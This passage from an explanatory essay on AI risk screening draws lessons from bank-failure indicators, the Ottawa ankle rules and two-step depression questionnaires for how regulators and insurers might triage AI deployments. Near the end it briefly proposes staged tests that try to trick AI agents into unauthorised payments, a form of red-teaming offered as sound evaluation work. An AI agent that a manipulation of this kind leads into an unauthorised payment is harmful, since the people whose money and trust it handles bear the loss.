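Haldane and Madouros found the opposite among 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio didn't. One possible reason is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them into riskier assets. Another is that risk weights work better for banks with simple businesses. A screen that works for giant companies may fail for small ones, so an AI form tested on frontier developers would need a separate test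 on start-ups.

They also used the American banks to test whether more indicators give better predictions. A model with five indicators fitted past failures well. But when they estimated it from random samples of 100 banks and used it to predict failures among other banks, it did worse than any of the five indicators alone, and worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. With samples of 1,000, it did better than assuming equal risk, but still worse than a single measure of liquidity (roughly, how much ready cash a bank has). An AI regulator with 100 deployments on record would face the same risk of mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

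Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, repeated the comparison with 116 large banks from 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed. The leverage ratio again predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio. But they point out that the banks were reporting under older rules with only a few risk categories, so neither study tested the far more complicated weights that came later.

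They then built a decision tree of four questions:

1. Is the leverage ratio below about 4.1%? If so, the bank gets a red flag.
2. Is the stock market value of the bank below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, red flag.
3. Does it have less than about $177 billion of wholesale funding, which is money from financial markets and other institutions that can vanish quickly? If so, green flag.
4. Are its retail loans more than about 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, red flag, and otherwise green.

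The tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed and 50% of those that survived. The leverage ratio alone flagged 74% of the failed banks and 35% of the survivors. In a sample of this size, the three extra questions catch about three more failing banks and raise about eleven more false alarms. They are worth asking only if missing a failure is at least three or four times as bad as a false alarm, which is probably true for a giant bank.

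A tree doesn't let good answers cancel a bad one, as a score that adds up points can. The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed state support, had a leverage ratio of 1.7% but did well on two of the other measures. The tree gives it a red flag at the first question, while a weighted sum might have let it pass. Aikman and colleagues also compared trees with a standard statistical model that weighs all four measures. The two did about equally well on banks left out of the fitting, and small changes in the set-up altered which one did better. But all of those banks went through the same crisis, so nobody knows how the tree would do in a different one.

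### Which ankles need an X-ray?

Emergency doctors have tested a short screen in more stages than the insurers or bank regulators have. *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) reports that only about 15% of people who go to hospital with an injured ankle have a significant fracture, but doctors almost always sent them for an X-ray. Ian Stiell and other researchers in Ottawa looked for a few checks that would show who could safely go without an X-ray.

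In *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992), doctors recorded 32 facts about each of 750 adults before the X-ray. The researchers measured how consistently doctors assessed each fact, then looked for a combination that identified every fracture. For people with pain near the ankle bones, three criteria were enough: age 55 or older, tenderness at particular points on the bone, and inability to put weight on the foot. All 70 ankle fractures were in people who met at least one of these criteria, and the rule would have avoided 36% of the ankle X-rays.

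A rule chosen to fit one set of patients will nearly always look good on those patients, so *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) tested its rules on 1,032 new ones. The ankle rule caught all 121 ankle fractures, but the rule for the middle of the foot missed one of 49. The researchers revised the rules and tested them on another 453 patients, where they caught all 69 fractures. Fifty of those fractures were in the ankle, and catching all 50 is still consistent with a true detection rate as low as 93%. If 5% of AI deployments are unsafe, an agency would need to test a risk screen on about 1,000 new deployments to include 50 unsafe ones and reach even that level of confidence.

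The researchers then checked whether doctors would use the rules. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) reports that ankle X-rays fell by 28% at a hospital that adopted the rules.

The questions work as a set, and some look nearly useless alone. In *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, a 2025 study of 144 children and adolescents, tenderness on the inner side of the ankle identified only 10% of fractures, and being unable to walk four steps identified 83%. A yes to at least one question identified every fracture. If the study's designers had ranked the questions one by one, as in the insurance study, they might have dropped one that the set needs.

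Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, combined 15 studies of 8,560 adults and found that the rule caught 91% of fractures, compared with 97% or more in earlier reviews, and correctly cleared 25% of people without a fracture. At that accuracy, doctors using the rule on 1,000 injured people, 150 of them with fractures, would send 226 home without an X-ray, including 14 with a broken ankle. The studies varied a lot, and three of them account for much of the drop from earlier reviews. If the ankle rule can lose accuracy when it moves between hospitals, a rule about AI systems should need retesting more often.

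### Two questions, then nine

The ankle rules flag many people who turn out to be fine, which is acceptable because the only consequence is an X-ray. An AI risk questionnaire could work the same way, with a short screen used to decide who has to fill in the long form. Depression researchers have compared this two-step approach with using either form alone.

A widely used questionnaire asks nine questions about symptoms of depression. The first two, on low mood and loss of interest or pleasure, also serve as a short form. Levis, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination with the PHQ-9*, compared the scores of 10,627 people in 44 studies with a diagnosis from an interview, usually by a trained interviewer. (The accuracy of the two questions alone comes from 48 studies.)

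| Method | Depressed people flagged | Others correctly cleared | People who answer all nine questions | People sent for further assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions | 91% | 67% | None | 43% |
| Nine questions | 86% | 85% | 100% | 25% |
| Two, then nine if positive | 82% | 87% | 43% | 23% |

The two-step version spares 57% of people the long form and is almost as accurate. It can't catch more cases than the nine questions alone, because a person has to score high on both forms to be flagged. The share of cases caught drops from 86% to 82%, but that difference could be due to chance.

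A two-step process can find more unsafe AI systems than the long form alone if it gives reviewers more time per form. Suppose an agency has 2,000 hours to review 1,000 deployments, 50 of them unsafe. If everyone sends in the long form, reviewers have two hours per form. Say they then spot 70% of the unsafe deployments and wrongly flag 20% of the safe ones.

Now suppose a five-question screen takes six minutes to read and flags 95% of the unsafe deployments and 30% of the safe ones. That leaves 333 long forms and more than five and a half hours for each. If the extra time lets reviewers spot 90% of the unsafe deployments they read about, and cuts their false alarms to 10%, the results are:

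| Method | Unsafe deployments found (of 50) | Safe deployments wrongly flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Long form for everyone | 35 | 190 |
| Screen alone | 48 | 285 |
| Screen, then long form | 43 | 29 |

The two-step process finds more than the long form alone if the screen's catch rate times the reviewers' new catch rate is higher than their old catch rate. Here, the extra hours have to raise the reviewers' rate from 70% to at least 74%. If more time doesn't help them, perhaps because the forms contain little worth reading closely, the screen saves work but doesn't find more.

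This example assumes that the screen and the long form make independent mistakes, but they didn't in the depression data. If they had, the two steps together would have correctly cleared about 95% of people without depression. They cleared 87%, probably in large part because the long form includes the short form's two questions, so people wrongly flagged by one tend to be wrongly flagged by the other. The second stage of an AI review should therefore add new evidence, such as logs or a staged test, and not just more questions about the same things.

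Levis and colleagues calculated the two-step results from answers people had already given, so their study doesn't show whether people respond differently when a good score on the short form lets them stop. AI teams very likely would respond differently, just as survey respondents learned to say no to filter questions, so the screen would need questions whose answers an official can check.

A screen can also be accurate without being useful. National guidelines in Canada and the UK recommend against routine depression screening, partly because trials haven't directly shown that it benefits patients. An agency could likewise identify unsafe deployments correctly but fail to take effective action.

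### Has anyone done this for AI?

No public study seems to have compared the answers on AI risk questionnaires or model cards with later incidents, audit findings or failed tests. The experiment that added model cards on Hugging Face measured downloads, which are a poor indicator of harm.

The closest work is *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), which presents a tool that takes a description of a new AI product and finds past failures that might be relevant to it. The researchers collected 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. GPT-4o sorted each incident and product by eight features, such as its technology, its users and the industry it serves. It also rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents for relevance, and the researchers trained a ranking program on those ratings.

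A language model compared the program's suggestions with those of a generic method and rated the program's better 86% of the time. The figure hardly changed for products from the following 20 months. Twenty-one people with some knowledge of AI then tried the program, and their comments led the researchers to add 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. After that, the model rated the program's suggestions better in 91% of comparisons.

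These percentages measure whether suggestions seem relevant, mostly as judged by a language model, not whether a product later caused harm. The tool might still improve an assessment, since practitioners wrote fuller answers when given vivid stories about possible harm. Tang and colleagues may also have the data for a first real test, with 9,688 products from before November 2024 and 1,688 incidents recorded after that. Someone could check which products appear in those incidents and whether any of the features predicted it. There might be very few matches, because most of the products are probably obscure and incident databases depend heavily on press coverage.

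Companies that insure against AI failures are better placed to test their questions, because they can ask applicants about their systems and later see their claims. They could repeat the 2023 cyber study for AI. No insurer appears to have published such an analysis, and without one there is no way to tell whether the questions on their AI application forms predict losses or were just borrowed from cyber insurance. Claims would also miss some harms, since a chatbot could give thousands of people slightly bad medical advice without ever causing a claim.

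A government could collect better data than an insurer. Canada already publishes completed impact assessments, so the answers are available. The government would need reviewers who haven't seen those answers to examine a random sample of the systems a year or two after launch, including ones that nobody has complained about.

### Will old failures predict new ones?

The main objection is that a screen built from past failures can miss new kinds of harm. In the bank data, for example, the tree cleared Wachovia, a large American bank, at the last question, despite its high level of wholesale funding. None of the four questions covered risky mortgages, and Wachovia's large holdings of them contributed to its downfall. AI also changes faster than banking, so by the time researchers know which 2024 chatbots caused harm, companies may be deploying agents that the screen's designers never considered.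 The cyber study was already partly out of date when it came out in 2023, because newer tools had replaced one of the products it asked about.

A long questionnaire has the same weakness, because its questions also come from hazards that someone has already thought of, but 320 questions are more likely to touch on a new hazard than ten are. An agency that shortens its form loses some of that advantage, but it can reduce the loss without sending everyone the long form.

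An organization could limit a short risk screen to the kinds of system it was tested on and send everything else straight to a full review. If the screen was tested only on chatbots, for example, an agent with access to a bank account should get the full review. The original studies of the Ottawa ankle rules, a short screen for fractures, included only adults, and later studies tested the rules on children.

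It could also fully review a random tenth of the deployments that pass. Suppose 700 pass and 14 of them have a hazard nobody has seen before. Reviewing 70 at random gives about a 77% chance of including at least one of the 14, though the reviewers would still have to recognise the hazard. Those reviews would also show whether the old questions still work.

How long it takes to get outcome data depends on the outcome. The ankle researchers could test a rule, revise it and test it again within a few years because an X-ray shows a fracture the same day. The closest equivalent for AI is a staged test. An agency could try to trick a few hundred AI agents into making an unauthorised payment, then see within weeks which questions had predicted the failures. Staged tests wouldn't work for slow harms, such as a hiring tool that turns away qualified people for years before anyone notices, so officials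 will have to rely on judgment for longer in those cases.
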